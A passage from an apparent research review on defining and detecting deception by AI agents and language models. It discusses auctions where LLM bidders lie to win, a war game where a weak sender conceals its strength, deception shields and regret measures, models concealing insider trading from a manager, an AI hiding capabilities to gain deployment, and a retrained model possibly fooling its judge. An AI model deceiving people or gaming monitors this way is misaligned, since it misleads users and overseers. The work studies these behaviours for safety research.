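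After a session, a bidder could reflect on the result and rewrite its own instructions. Ying and colleagues call this self-evolution, although it happened only once per experiment and did not change the model's parameters. The table shows the range across six models whose instructions did not mention deception.

| | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Share of contracts won | 0.02–0.10 | 0.20–0.48 |
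| Sessions with a false claim | 0.84–0.94 | 0.90–0.98 |
| Turns with a false claim | 0.36–0.64 | 0.48–0.78 |
| False claims per session | 3.02–3.62 | 3.42–3.92 |

The table doesn't support Ying and colleagues' conclusion that competition leads agents to develop deception spontaneously as an evolutionarily stable strategy. At least 84% of sessions contained a false claim before any bidder had revised anything, so the models already tended to make false claims when the sessions began. A single revision also can't test whether deception is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a population using it can resist rivals that use a different strategy.

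Lying also seems unlikely to explain the increase in contracts won. The number of false claims per session rose by no more than 16% for any model, while every model's win rate at least quadrupled. The earlier win rates are suspiciously low, too. They come from sessions in which each bidder spoke once, and neither bidding position won more than a tenth of the time, although the client was instructed to pick one of the two. With only one turn per session, the second and third rows of the table should also be identical before revision under the paper's definitions, but they differ widely.

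In a smaller experiment, some bidders were advised not to lie but still made false claims in about 40% of turns. Two of the three models made more than five per session, compared with about 3.7 for bidders without this advice. Ying and colleagues interpret this as honest bidders having to work harder to persuade, but the measure counts false claims, so the advice seems to have produced more of them in fewer turns. High win rates in this group are therefore weak evidence of how well honesty works.

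A better test would be to correct the false claims in the bidders' actual messages, change nothing else, and show the client both versions. If the client chooses the same bidder both times, the lies made no difference. Unlike the auditor's count, this test would separate the effect of false information from that of fluent salesmanship.

### Private reasoning as evidence of intent

To count something as deception, some studies in this section require a false statement and others require an effect on a receiver, but none requires both.

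| Study | What it counts or rewards | Must a statement be false? | Must a belief change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aitchison and colleagues | actions with a Bayes factor below 1 | no | yes, by the sender's estimate |
| Sarkar and colleagues | impostors' messages that lower belief in the truth | no | yes |
| Milkowski and Weninger | false, incomplete or vague statements | no | no |
| *Telling FIBS* | statements that are false given what the speaker knows | yes | no |
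| Ying and colleagues | claims that conflict with a private profile | yes | no |

None of these measures shows what the sender was trying to do. Language models can provide further evidence because they can write plans that the receiver never sees. For example, a bidder may write that it will promise delivery in 14 days because the client would reject 21. If it writes this before making the promise, the false claim is unlikely to be a mistake, and the bidder has stated its intended effect.

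Ying and colleagues examined bidders' reflections for plans to deceive. When given no advice for or against lying, Gemini explicitly chose deception in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%. However, the rules already allowed these bidders to misrepresent themselves if it helped them win, so their reflections show that the models could plan a lie when permitted, but not that they came up with the idea unprompted. When the advice encouraged deception, the models may have written plans to deceive only because they were following it.

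The researchers also asked bidders afterwards whether they had deceived anyone. Bidders without advice, and those advised to be honest, admitted every deception the auditor had found. Among bidders encouraged to deceive, Gemini admitted only 67% and Qwen 70%. Ying and colleagues regard the full admissions as proof that the earlier lies were calculated. But a model that can compare its statement with its profile afterwards may not have done so before speaking. A bidder may also fail to admit a lie because it was advised to win at all costs, rather than because it deceived itself.

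Written reasoning may also be becoming less reliable as evidence. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that monitors catch misbehaviour partly by reading a model's reasoning, and that several of the properties that let them catch it are weakening.

Researchers can still test a written plan against behaviour. If a bidder writes that it is hiding its 21-day schedule because the client needs the website in 14 days, researchers can extend the deadline to 30 days. A bidder that acts on its stated reason should now give its real schedule. If it still promises 14 days, its stated reason did not explain the lie.

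## A two-player war game that tests for intent

Extending the client's deadline tests a bidder's stated reason for lying by taking that reason away. An experimenter can run a similar test on an agent that writes nothing down by guaranteeing the result it may be after and checking whether it still acts the same way. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) builds this test into an algorithm and tries it on a game in which a weak army can avoid an attack by behaving like a strong one. The weak army deceives its opponent according to the intent test, but not according to Skyrms's definition, which requires a deceptive signal to shift the receiver's probabilities away from the truth.

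### Intention as a counterfactual

The idea comes from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which holds that an agent intends an outcome if it would be content with another action were that outcome guaranteed anyway. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone pulls a lever that sends it onto a side track, where it kills one. If the five had been certain to survive anyway, the person would have had no reason to pull the lever, so the person intended to save them. The person did not intend to kill the one, because they would still have pulled the lever to save the five if that death had been certain anyway.

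Let $a$ be the action the agent chose, $u$ its payoff, and $O$ a set of outcomes. The agent intends to affect the outcomes in $O$ if

$$E[u(a)] \;\le\; \max_{a' \in \mathrm{REF}(a)} E\left[u(a',\, O \leftarrow O_a)\right]$$

and no smaller set of outcomes would make this true. On the left is what the agent expects from $a$. On the right is what it would expect from the best alternative if the outcomes in $O$ still turned out as they do under $a$. The definition uses sets because an agent can have several reasons. A man who plants a bomb to kill two relatives might still plant it if either death alone were certain, and lose his motive only if both were.

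Whether an agent intends an outcome can depend on the reference set, $\mathrm{REF}(a)$, which contains the alternatives to which its action is compared. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job that pays the same and would please his parents.

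Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a flaw in the part of the definition that identifies which outcome an agent intends. That part selects the best outcome the agent considers possible, even if the agent can't influence it. Under this definition, a video recommender that earns the most when users fall asleep with the app running would intend that outcome, even though it can't put anyone to sleep. Ward and colleagues' version requires the agent's decision to be a cause of the intended outcome.

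### The war game

Sahbane and colleagues describe their games with causal graphs, in which each point is a variable and arrows show which variables depend on which. Some variables are random, some are agents' decisions and some are payoffs. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent can see when it decides. Once the random variables and the agents' policies are fixed, they determine all the other variables. An experimenter can then replace any variable with a constant and calculate what would have happened.

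In the war game, the sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The sender sees its own strength and either defends or retreats. The receiver sees this choice but not the sender's strength, and decides whether to attack. The receiver earns 1 for attacking a weak sender or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The sender gains 2 if there is no attack and 1 for taking the action it prefers given its strength.

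| Sender | Payoff if the receiver holds off | Payoff if the receiver attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, defends | 3 | 1 |
| Strong, retreats | 2 | 0 |
| Weak, defends | 2 | 0 |
| Weak, retreats | 3 | 1 |

In the equilibrium that Sahbane and colleagues study, the sender always defends, and the receiver attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak sender gets a payoff of 2 by defending and would get 1 by retreating, because the receiver would attack. If the receiver were certain not to attack, the weak sender would retreat and get 3. It therefore defends to prevent the attack. A strong sender would defend even if no attack were possible, so preventing one is not its reason.

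The same comparison can be made between whole policies. Always defending earns the sender 2.9 on average, while the honest policy, in which strong senders defend and weak ones retreat, earns 2.8. If attacks were ruled out, the honest policy would earn 3, so the sender would have no reason to prefer always defending.

The test for belief also depends only on behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it was false. When the receiver sees a defence, it holds off, just as it would if it could see that the sender was strong, but it would attack if it could see that the sender was weak. It therefore believes that the sender is strong, which is false when the sender is weak.

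Sahbane and colleagues say that a sender deceives a receiver about a proposition if three conditions hold:

1. The sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision.
2. The receiver believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. The sender does not believe the proposition.

A weak sender that defends meets all three conditions, but the definition of belief has some odd effects here. The receiver thinks there is a 10% chance that the sender is weak, yet it counts as believing the sender is strong because it must choose between only two actions. The sender defends whether it is strong or weak, so by this definition it has no belief about its own strength, even though it has just observed it. This satisfies the third condition, but a sender that didn't know its own strength would satisfy it too.

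### Why Skyrms's definition gives the opposite answer

Since both types defend, Bayes' rule leaves the receiver's belief where it started:

$$P(\text{strong} \mid \text{defend}) = \frac{0.9 \times 1}{0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1} = 0.9.$$

The weak sender does better, and the receiver worse, than if the receiver knew the truth, so two of Skyrms's conditions hold. But the defence carries no information, so it doesn't lower the probability of the true state or raise that of a false one, as misinformation would.

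The two definitions differ on what a deceiver has to do. Under Skyrms's definition, it has to make the receiver's beliefs worse. Under Sahbane and colleagues' definition, it has to intentionally cause the receiver to act on a false belief, but it doesn't have to cause the belief itself.

Skyrms's answer has some merit. The receiver is right 90% of the time, as often as it would be if it ignored the sender. Its belief is also the correct one for someone who knows the sender's policy. The sender seems only to have failed to inform it.

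However, a weak sender could correct the receiver's mistake by retreating, and it gives up a point to avoid doing so. Sobel's definition counts this as deception because it compares the receiver's belief with the belief that another action would have produced. If the receiver has good reason to attack after a retreat, it must think the sender is at least 50% likely to be weak, whereas defending leaves that probability at 10%.

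Skyrms's definition also gives an awkward result as the weak sender defends more often. If it defends half the time, a defence lowers the probability that the sender is weak from 0.1 to about 0.053, which counts as deceptive. If it defends 99% of the time, the probability still falls slightly, to 0.099. If it always defends, the probability stays at 0.1 and the defence no longer counts as deceptive, even though this is when the receiver makes the most mistakes.

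The weak sender's defence is best described as concealment. It exploits partial observability, because it benefits the sender only while the receiver cannot see the sender's strength, and it gives the receiver no new false belief. But it also keeps the receiver from the attack that the truth would support, so it counts as misdirection when compared with what the receiver would have done after a retreat. The intent test shows that the defence is not a by-product, but it can't be used to distinguish exploitation from misdirection, because a thief hiding in shadow would also change its route if the guard were certain not to catch it.

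### Training a sender not to deceive

Sahbane and colleagues' deception check takes a sender's policy, an alternative policy, the receiver's policy and a proposition, such as "the sender is strong". It tests whether the three conditions hold in every setting of the chance variables, and labels the whole policy deceptive if they all hold in at least one setting. In the war game, the policy of always defending doesn't meet the conditions when the sender is strong, because the proposition is then true, but it does when the sender is weak, so the check labels the policy deceptive.

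They use this check as a shield, a monitor that stops an agent from adopting unsafe behaviour. Shields usually block single actions. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the program works out before training which actions are too risky and blocks them at every step. Sahbane and colleagues' shield instead accepts or rejects whole policies. It starts with a policy known to be safe and tests the one that would earn the most reward. If the check finds no deception, that policy becomes the new reference. Otherwise, the sender keeps the old one.

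The other method they tried removes the sender's incentive to influence the receiver. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) introduced it for parts of the world that an agent should not use as a means to an end. In the paper's simplest example, an agent can take a long path to an ice cream for a reward of 1, or push a person into a river and take a short path for a reward of 10. During training, the reward is calculated as if the person stayed put whatever the agent did, so the agent learns to take the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short one.

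In the war game, this means deleting the arrow from the sender's decision to the receiver's. Retreating no longer makes an attack more likely, so a weak sender learns to retreat. Training with scrambled messages removes the same connection, but its purpose is to find out why a behaviour arose rather than to prevent it.

Deleting the arrow fails in a second game, where the sender can earn points only through the receiver. A number, 0, 1 or 2, is drawn at random, and the receiver bets on it after seeing the sender's report. The sender normally gains when the bet is right. In one round in ten, which only the sender can recognise, it gains more if the receiver bets on the next number up (or on 0 if the number is 2). The sender does best by telling the truth in ordinary rounds and lying in the special ones, and the receiver still does best by believing every report.

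| Training | War game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | deceptive, highest reward | deceptive, highest reward |
| Influence removed | honest, best reward for an honest sender | not deceptive, but learns nothing |
| Shielding | honest, best reward for an honest sender | honest, best reward for an honest sender |

With the arrow deleted, no report in the betting game affects the sender's reward, so the sender has no reason to prefer true reports to false or random ones. Shielding rules out only the policy that lies, and it does better than deleting the arrow in one of the two games. This shows that removing all influence can be too blunt, but it is little evidence of how often that happens.

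The betting game involves deception under both Skyrms's definition and the intent test. If the number is 0 and the sender reports 1, the receiver's probability for 0 falls from 1/3 to 0.1, and its probability for 1 rises from 1/3 to 0.9. Yet the receiver gains a lot by listening, since it wins 90% of its bets instead of a third. In the war game, which involves no deception under Skyrms's definition, the receiver gains nothing by watching.

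Removing an incentive to mislead doesn't prevent an agent from misleading by accident. Farquhar and colleagues also trained a simulated recommender system without any incentive to change its users' tastes. The users' tastes still drifted, though less than under ordinary training, and even random recommendations caused some drift. If weak senders in the war game happened to prefer defending, deleting the arrow would make no difference, and they would go on misleading the receiver as a by-product of that preference.

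### What the result depends on

The test compares the sender's policy with an alternative, and a poor choice of alternative can hide deception. Suppose the alternative is to retreat whatever the sender's type. With attacks ruled out, this would earn 2 for a strong sender and 3 for a weak one, or 2.1 on average. That is less than the 2.9 from always defending, so the sender would still prefer to defend, and the test would detect no intention to prevent an attack. A shield that started from this alternative could accept the deceptive policy, even though always retreating is not itself deceptive about being strong. This problem arises when the test averages payoffs over both types, as Ward and colleagues' formal definition does. Comparing only the weak sender's two actions would avoid it.

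The tester also has to choose which proposition to test in advance. A sender that passes the check for "the sender is strong" may still be deceiving the receiver about something else.

Both games use a receiver with a fixed policy, on the grounds that the sender lies too rarely to make disbelief worthwhile. A receiver that kept learning might behave differently. If the sender always defends, the receiver sees a retreat only when the sender is exploring, so it gets almost no feedback on how to respond to one. It could gradually start leaving retreating senders alone, and weak senders would then have no reason to defend.

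Each game also lasts only one exchange. In a longer game, a sender can tell the truth for many rounds so that it will be believed later, and checking each round separately would miss this purpose.

The check tries every possible setting in these games, two in the war game and six in the betting game, so it can't miss a deceptive one. Stratego has far too many possible arrangements to try them all, so the check would need sampling, which Sahbane and colleagues suggest for larger problems. But if a sender lies in one setting in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 settings would miss the lie more than a third of the time. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also expect calculating intentions to be intractable in general, but manageable when only a few outcomes affect the agent's payoff.

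Finally, the graph assumes that the game is common knowledge. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends such graphs to agents that disagree about which game they are playing. In the paper's example, an AI system thinks a human is testing it for dangerous capabilities, so it hides them in the hope that the human will deploy it. The human can already see its capabilities and is really testing its honesty. The system tries to deceive the human, but the human has no false belief. A tester who used only the human's graph would find that hiding the capabilities lowers the system's chance of deployment, and could not explain why the system hid them.

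### Testing a trained network

Ward and colleagues also give a version of the test that doesn't require knowing what the agent wants. If fixing an outcome changes the agent's policy, the agent intended that outcome. They applied this version to published results on agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs right to collect a coin. One agent had always found the coin at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end once it had the coin.

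The matching experiment in the war game is to replace the receiver with one that never attacks and see whether weak senders start to retreat. But as with the thief and the blindfolded guard, a trained sender may carry on as before because it can't tell that anything has changed, and retraining it would show only what training rewards. It would be better to include some visibly marked harmless receivers from the start of training, so that the sender can learn to respond to the mark. Similarly, to test the receiver's belief, some training games would have to show it the sender's true strength. Otherwise, its response to that information would be meaningless.

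None of this requires the network to plan. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) cites the legal philosopher Antony Duff, who holds that an agent intends an effect if it would regard its action as a failure without that effect. A weak sender that defends and is attacked anyway gets 0, its worst possible result. It is still unclear whether a network regards this as a failure, but the behavioural test does not depend on the answer.

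Another approach is to measure how hard a policy works towards an event. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, define an intention quotient,

$$\rho = \frac{P_\pi - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}},$$

where $P_\pi$ is the probability that the agent's policy brings the event about, and $P_{\max}$ and $P_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy could achieve. If the highest and lowest are close together, the agent had little control and the evidence is weak. The method needs only one trained policy and a model of its environment, and it can generate similar scenarios when the original one is inconclusive. This doesn't always help. In *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which applies the method to three simulated drivers and a possible collision with a pedestrian, one driver's quotient settled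 at about 0.53, between the thresholds for intentional and unintentional behaviour.

In the war game, the quotient for avoiding an attack is 1 for weak senders, because defending always prevents an attack and retreating always brings one. But it is also 1 for strong senders, who would defend anyway. The main purpose of the intent test is to distinguish an agent's reason for acting from a welcome side effect, and the quotient can't do that.

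Both methods need a model of the game. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that learns its model from data during training, and reports that this creates a trade-off between safety and exploration. A shield against deception would also have to learn how the receiver responds, including to actions the sender rarely takes.

### Attempts with language models

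With a language model, an experimenter can change the game by editing the prompt. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that a user was having a heart attack and wanted to know whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

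The method can also give misleading results. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues think that naming the explosive may have alerted the model to what it was translating, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the same general problem, that a language model's beliefs change easily with its context. The added sentence is meant to guarantee one outcome, but it can also change the model's beliefs about its situation.

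Some recent work measures deception without testing for intent. In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four language models each choose one of four rooms. Choosing one room loses a point, and the others hold food that is worth less when shared. Only one model knows which room to avoid. Across eight models and 392 runs, the informed model behaved deceptively 73% of the time, but this includes staying silent. Only one run was classified under false statements about a room's safety or the model's own knowledge. Reserving a food room for the informed model could test for intent. If it had kept quiet to avoid sharing, it should now be willing to warn the others.

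*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) looks for intent in a model's internal activations. It compares promises to cooperate that the model planned to break with promises it meant to keep but broke because the game randomly reversed its action. A classifier using the activations separated the two perfectly, while one using only the messages scored 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Only 25 of the 1,261 promises were broken by accidental reversals, so the perfect score needs repeating on a larger sample. The result also shows only that the model planned to break its promise, not that it made the promise in order to be believed.

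*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) is the closest recent attempt at an intent test. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 played a trading system that had used inside information, and a manager asked about it. In one version the manager already knew, so hiding the information could not mislead her. The payoff was the same in both versions, but the preference for concealment was higher when the manager didn't know, on average by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. The wording of the questions had a large effect on these differences, which were 59 and 25 points with positively framed questions but only 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones.

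Shkolnikov measured the models' preferences before they produced an answer, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. A model that strongly prefers the truth will occasionally produce a false answer by chance, and no one can tell this from a lie by reading a single transcript. The same problem arises with any policy that randomises, including a poker player's.

He also asked where the strategy came from. Giving the models a motive for concealment had much less effect than also telling them what to hide. That addition raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Even when a model conceals something without being told what to hide, it may be repeating a tactic from its training text. A small network trained from scratch on the war game has no such text, so if it learns to defend when weak, the tactic must have come from the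 game and its rewards.

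## A house seller and a naive buyer

An intent test depends on what the sender was trying to achieve. A buyer who has wasted an afternoon at an unsuitable house may simply complain that they would have been better off never speaking to the seller. *Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) turns this complaint into a measure of deception called regret. Regret can be calculated without knowing the sender's goals, but it requires a model of how the receiver thinks, and different models can give different results.

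### Better off without the seller

The seller (the sender) knows the true state $s$ of the house and sends a message. The buyer (the receiver) starts with a prior belief $b^0$, updates it using its own assumptions about how sellers choose messages, which may be wrong, and takes the action that seems best. The seller can't see the buyer's belief or these assumptions, and learns about them only from what the buyer does. A seller rewarded for sales can still learn which messages bring buyers to the house.

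Receiver regret compares what the buyer earns after hearing the seller with what it would have earned on its prior belief:

$$\text{Regret}(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} E_{a \sim \pi_L(b^0)}\left[r_L(s,a)\right] - \sum_{t=0}^{T} E_{a \sim \pi_L(b^t)}\left[r_L(s,a)\right].$$

Here $\pi_L$ is the buyer's policy, $r_L$ is its reward, and $b^t$ is its belief after the seller's messages up to time $t$. Positive regret means that listening made the buyer worse off. The paper calls the seller deceptive if regret is positive, neutral if it is zero, and altruistic if it is negative. The paper's printed equation subtracts in the opposite order, which contradicts its text, so the version here follows the text.

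The reward can measure the result of the buyer's decision or the accuracy of its beliefs, and the two can conflict. Suppose the buyer needs a house with many bedrooms. A visit is worth 1 if the house has them and −1 if it doesn't, and staying at home is worth 0. Of the houses, 30% have many bedrooms and many bathrooms, 10% have many bedrooms only, 10% have many bathrooms only, and 50% have neither. Before hearing anything, the buyer gives each feature a probability of 0.4 and stays at home.

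This buyer believes whatever the seller says and infers nothing from what the seller leaves out. The numbers are invented, but the bathrooms come from an example in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, the follow-up paper by Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025). Belief regret is the increase in the buyer's total error over the two features.

| The house really has | Seller mentions | Belief in many bathrooms | Belief in many bedrooms | Buyer | Task regret | Belief regret |
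|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the bathrooms | many bathrooms (true) | 1 | 0.75 | visits | +1 | −0.25 |
| Only the bathrooms | many bedrooms (false) | 0.75 | 1 | visits | +1 | +0.25 |
| Only the bathrooms | few bedrooms (true) | 0.17 | 0 | stays at home | 0 | −0.17 |
| Only the bedrooms | many bathrooms (false) | 1 | 0.75 | visits | −1 | +0.25 |

In the first row, the seller tells the truth, but most houses with many bathrooms also have many bedrooms, so the buyer wrongly assumes this one does too and wastes a trip. Task regret counts this as deception, but belief regret doesn't, because the buyer's beliefs about the bathrooms improve more than its beliefs about the bedrooms worsen. In the last row, the seller's lie leads the buyer to a suitable house, so the seller is altruistic by task regret and deceptive by belief regret. A designer could give bedrooms more weight in belief regret,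 but would first have to know what the buyer needs.

To find out which version people agree with, Abdulhai and colleagues showed 50 people ten exchanges in each of three scenarios and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how deceptive each one was. A language model had turned the sender's choices into ordinary sentences. The table gives the correlation of each measure with the human ratings.

| Scenario | Task regret | Belief regret | Both combined | GPT-4's judgement |
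|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk between colleagues | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

People's ratings followed the receiver's beliefs more closely than its results. The combined measure does best partly because a regression fitted its weights to the ratings, and the paper doesn't report a test on ratings outside the regression. Even so, a correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the nutrition ratings. The paper suggests the ratings were noisy because it was unclear how the listener would interpret what it heard.

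### Belief change and belief misalignment

The 2025 paper moved from single messages to whole conversations between language models. One model played a seller who knew which of five features a house had, such as a garage or a quiet neighbourhood. Another played a buyer who had private preferences and was not told to be suspicious. In three other tasks, a nutritionist advised a patient, a charity worker asked for a donation, and two agents divided books, hats and balls between them.

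The paper first tried a measure that it calls "deceptive regret". Despite the name, this measure isn't the regret defined in 2024. It is the average distance that the listener's beliefs move with each of the sender's $n$ messages:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \lVert b^t - b^{t-1} \rVert_1.$$

The double bars add up the changes over all the features. Since the formula doesn't depend on which beliefs are true, a seller who corrects a buyer's mistakes can score as high as one who creates them. In one of the paper's examples, a buyer began by believing that a house had all five features, when it had only three. The seller answered every question honestly, and the buyer ended up with no false beliefs. Along the way, the buyer's beliefs changed by 2, 3 and 1 features, for an average of 2, which is high for this task.

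Belief misalignment adds the comparison with the truth. If $\phi$ lists the features the house really has, it is

$$\frac{1}{n} \left( \lVert \phi - b^n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b^0 \rVert_1 \right).$$

For a single message, this is the same as belief regret in the table of houses. The honest seller reduced the buyer's mistakes from two to none, which gives a score of (0 − 2)/3, or about −0.67.

Belief misalignment can also detect a sender that misleads without stating a falsehood. In another example, a customer asked a sales agent whether a laptop had a touchscreen. It didn't, but the agent praised the "responsive panel" and never answered the question. The customer ended up believing the laptop had every feature they wanted, although it was heavy, had a short battery life and lacked a touchscreen. Measures that score each statement for deception gave the agent a 0, while belief misalignment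 was 0.6.

But another language model guessed the buyer's beliefs by reading each conversation. Neither the buyer nor a person reported them. In the example of the honest seller, the guesses look unreliable. After the seller's first message, which didn't mention a backyard, the estimated belief in a backyard fell from 1 to 0. After the second, the estimated belief in a quiet neighbourhood fell to 0, although the seller had just described the neighbourhood as very quiet. The example also lists three changes of belief for only two messages from the seller. The paper's formal model of a naive listener, who thinks that any stated feature is very likely to be true, would not have produced these changes.

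Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with belief misalignment, 0.74 with belief change, and between 0.58 and 0.67 with the three measures based on individual statements. With 60 conversations, the difference between 0.79 and 0.74 could easily be chance. The better reason to prefer belief misalignment is that belief change doesn't distinguish teaching from misleading.

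### How often the models deceived

Abdulhai and colleagues report that language models deceived their listeners in about 26% of turns without being told to. This figure matches the average of one of the simpler measures, in which a judge model decided whether each message was intended to deceive. It therefore measures apparent intent, not damage to the listener's beliefs.

They also report a rate of 43% for models trained with human feedback, a common way of making models more helpful and honest. None of the paper's tables contains this figure. In its table of belief misalignment, the six models with such training or similar instruction tuning average 0.41, and the two without it average 0.43. This training therefore made little difference overall, though it did in some tasks. Instruction tuning raised the larger Llama model's score from 0.20 to 0.67 in the house sale and lowered it from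 0.52 to 0.33 in the nutrition task.

These scores measure changes in the accuracy of the buyer's beliefs, not how often the seller deceived. Raw belief misalignment is negative when a listener's beliefs become more accurate, and in the house sale it usually lay between −1 and 0.5. The paper rescales it to between 0 and 1 but doesn't explain how. If the rescaling is linear over that range, a seller who leaves the buyer's beliefs exactly as accurate as before would score 0.67. In that case, none of the eight models made buyers' beliefs less accurate on average.

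Oddly, some models scored higher when told to be honest than when told to lie. In the house sale, the larger instruction-tuned Llama model scored 0.75 when told to tell the truth and 0.47 when told to lie. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that models may overcorrect, for example by adding so many caveats that they confuse the listener. Errors in the estimated beliefs could also explain the result. Counting the false statements in the same conversations would help, because a model that was honest but confusing should have made few of them.

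Finally, they retrained a small Llama model on the house sale, using reinforcement learning that penalized belief misalignment. Its misalignment score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the instruction-tuned version of the same model, a reported reduction of 77.6%. The percentage depends on where the scale puts zero, so it doesn't mean the seller deceived buyers 77.6% less often. The retrained seller's task reward was also lower, at 0.40 instead of 0.53, although both rewards varied widely between conversations.

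The retrained seller may have become more informative, or it may have learned to produce sentences that cause the judge model to make errors in the seller's favour. The final score can't distinguish these possibilities because it came from the same kind of estimate as the training penalty. Asking human buyers what they believed after talking to each version of the seller would show which happened.

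### Honest mistakes

Regret and belief misalignment don't depend on why the seller said what it did. A seller who wrongly remembers that a house has a garage gets the same score as one who invents the garage, and so does a seller whose misleading phrase is a by-product of training.

Some researchers accept this deliberately. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, leaves intent out of its definition of deception because a transcript can't show it. It checks only whether the system misrepresented what the auditors treat as true. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) uses the term "behavioral deception" for misleading outputs that come from a model's training rather than from any goal that deception serves. In contrast, the monitor in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) first considers ten innocent explanations, including ordinary error and harmless omission, and reports deception only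 when the evidence clearly favours it over all of them.

Anyone who wants to change the behaviour still needs to know its cause. Giving the seller an accurate list of features should stop it from inventing a garage by mistake, but not from lying about one. Regret can identify conversations worth testing for intent, but it can't replace the test.

### Suspicious buyers

The score also depends on which buyer the researcher assumes. Suppose that the seller truthfully mentions the many bathrooms in a house with few bedrooms, but the buyer suspects that a fraction $q$ of sellers would say the same about a house without them. After hearing the claim, the buyer's probability for many bedrooms is

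$$\frac{0.3 + 0.1q}{0.4 + 0.6q}.$$

The buyer visits only if this is above 1/2, which requires $q$ to be below 1/2. A trusting buyer therefore has a regret of 1 and a suspicious one has a regret of 0, although the house, the seller and the sentence are the same. Bayesian belief manipulation in Rescue the General similarly depends on the receiver's expectations.

Abdulhai and colleagues defend the naive buyer by arguing that people usually don't expect to be deceived. A naive model can also show what a message would do to someone who trusted it, even if the actual listener didn't. But it will overstate the harm to a listener who has learned how sellers talk. If every seller adds one to the number of bedrooms, for example, an experienced buyer subtracts one. *Truth and Deception* (2026) analyses senders that incur one penalty for lying and another for deceiving, and finds that a predictable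 bias doesn't distort the receiver's belief in equilibrium.

A buyer that knows the seller's policy can't have positive regret on average, since it could always ignore the seller and act on its prior belief. Suppose sellers mention bathrooms whenever a house has many of them. Then 30% of houses lead to a good visit and 10% to a wasted one, so the buyer gains 0.2 per house. Its average regret is −0.2, even though each wasted visit has a regret of +1. If sellers instead mentioned bathrooms only when bedrooms were lacking, every visit would be wasted, and average regret would be positive until the buyer learned the pattern. Positive regret over many houses is therefore good evidence that the buyer misunderstands the seller's policy.

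Regret does not detect deception that keeps the receiver in a mistake it would have made anyway. In the war game, the receiver holds off after seeing a defence, but it would also have held off on its prior belief, so its regret is zero even when the sender is weak. A seller who hides damp from a buyer who was going to visit anyway also causes no regret. Sobel's comparison with the sender's other possible messages can detect both cases.

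### Buyers that think about sellers

A more sophisticated buyer might ask what the seller expects it to conclude. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) models agents that reason about each other to different depths. An agent at depth −1 treats others as part of the environment. An agent at depth 0 assumes others are at depth −1, an agent at depth 1 assumes they are at depth 0, and so on. No agent can represent one that reasons more deeply than itself.

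They apply this model to an ultimatum game with 12 rounds. In each round, the sender has one unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver accepts, the two split the money as proposed, and if it refuses, both get nothing. A receiver at depth 0 expects one of two types of sender. Some senders make offers at random, so the receiver should accept whatever it is offered. Others start with offers near zero but raise them after a refusal, up to a limit, so the receiver does better by refusing at first.

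A sender at depth 1 can predict all of this and pretends to be random. It starts with a fairly generous offer, which the receiver would hardly expect from a sender that raises its offers only under pressure. Then it cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is as likely to produce a run of low offers as any other run, so the receiver still believes the sender is random and accepts. In the simulations, the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

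Alon and colleagues set four conditions for deception:

1. The deceptive policy earns the sender at least as much as any other.
2. For some part of the game, the receiver finds a false description of the sender at least as likely as the true one.
3. The false belief leads the receiver to act in a way that is worse for it and better for the sender.
4. The sender reasons more deeply than the receiver, so the receiver can't work out what is happening.

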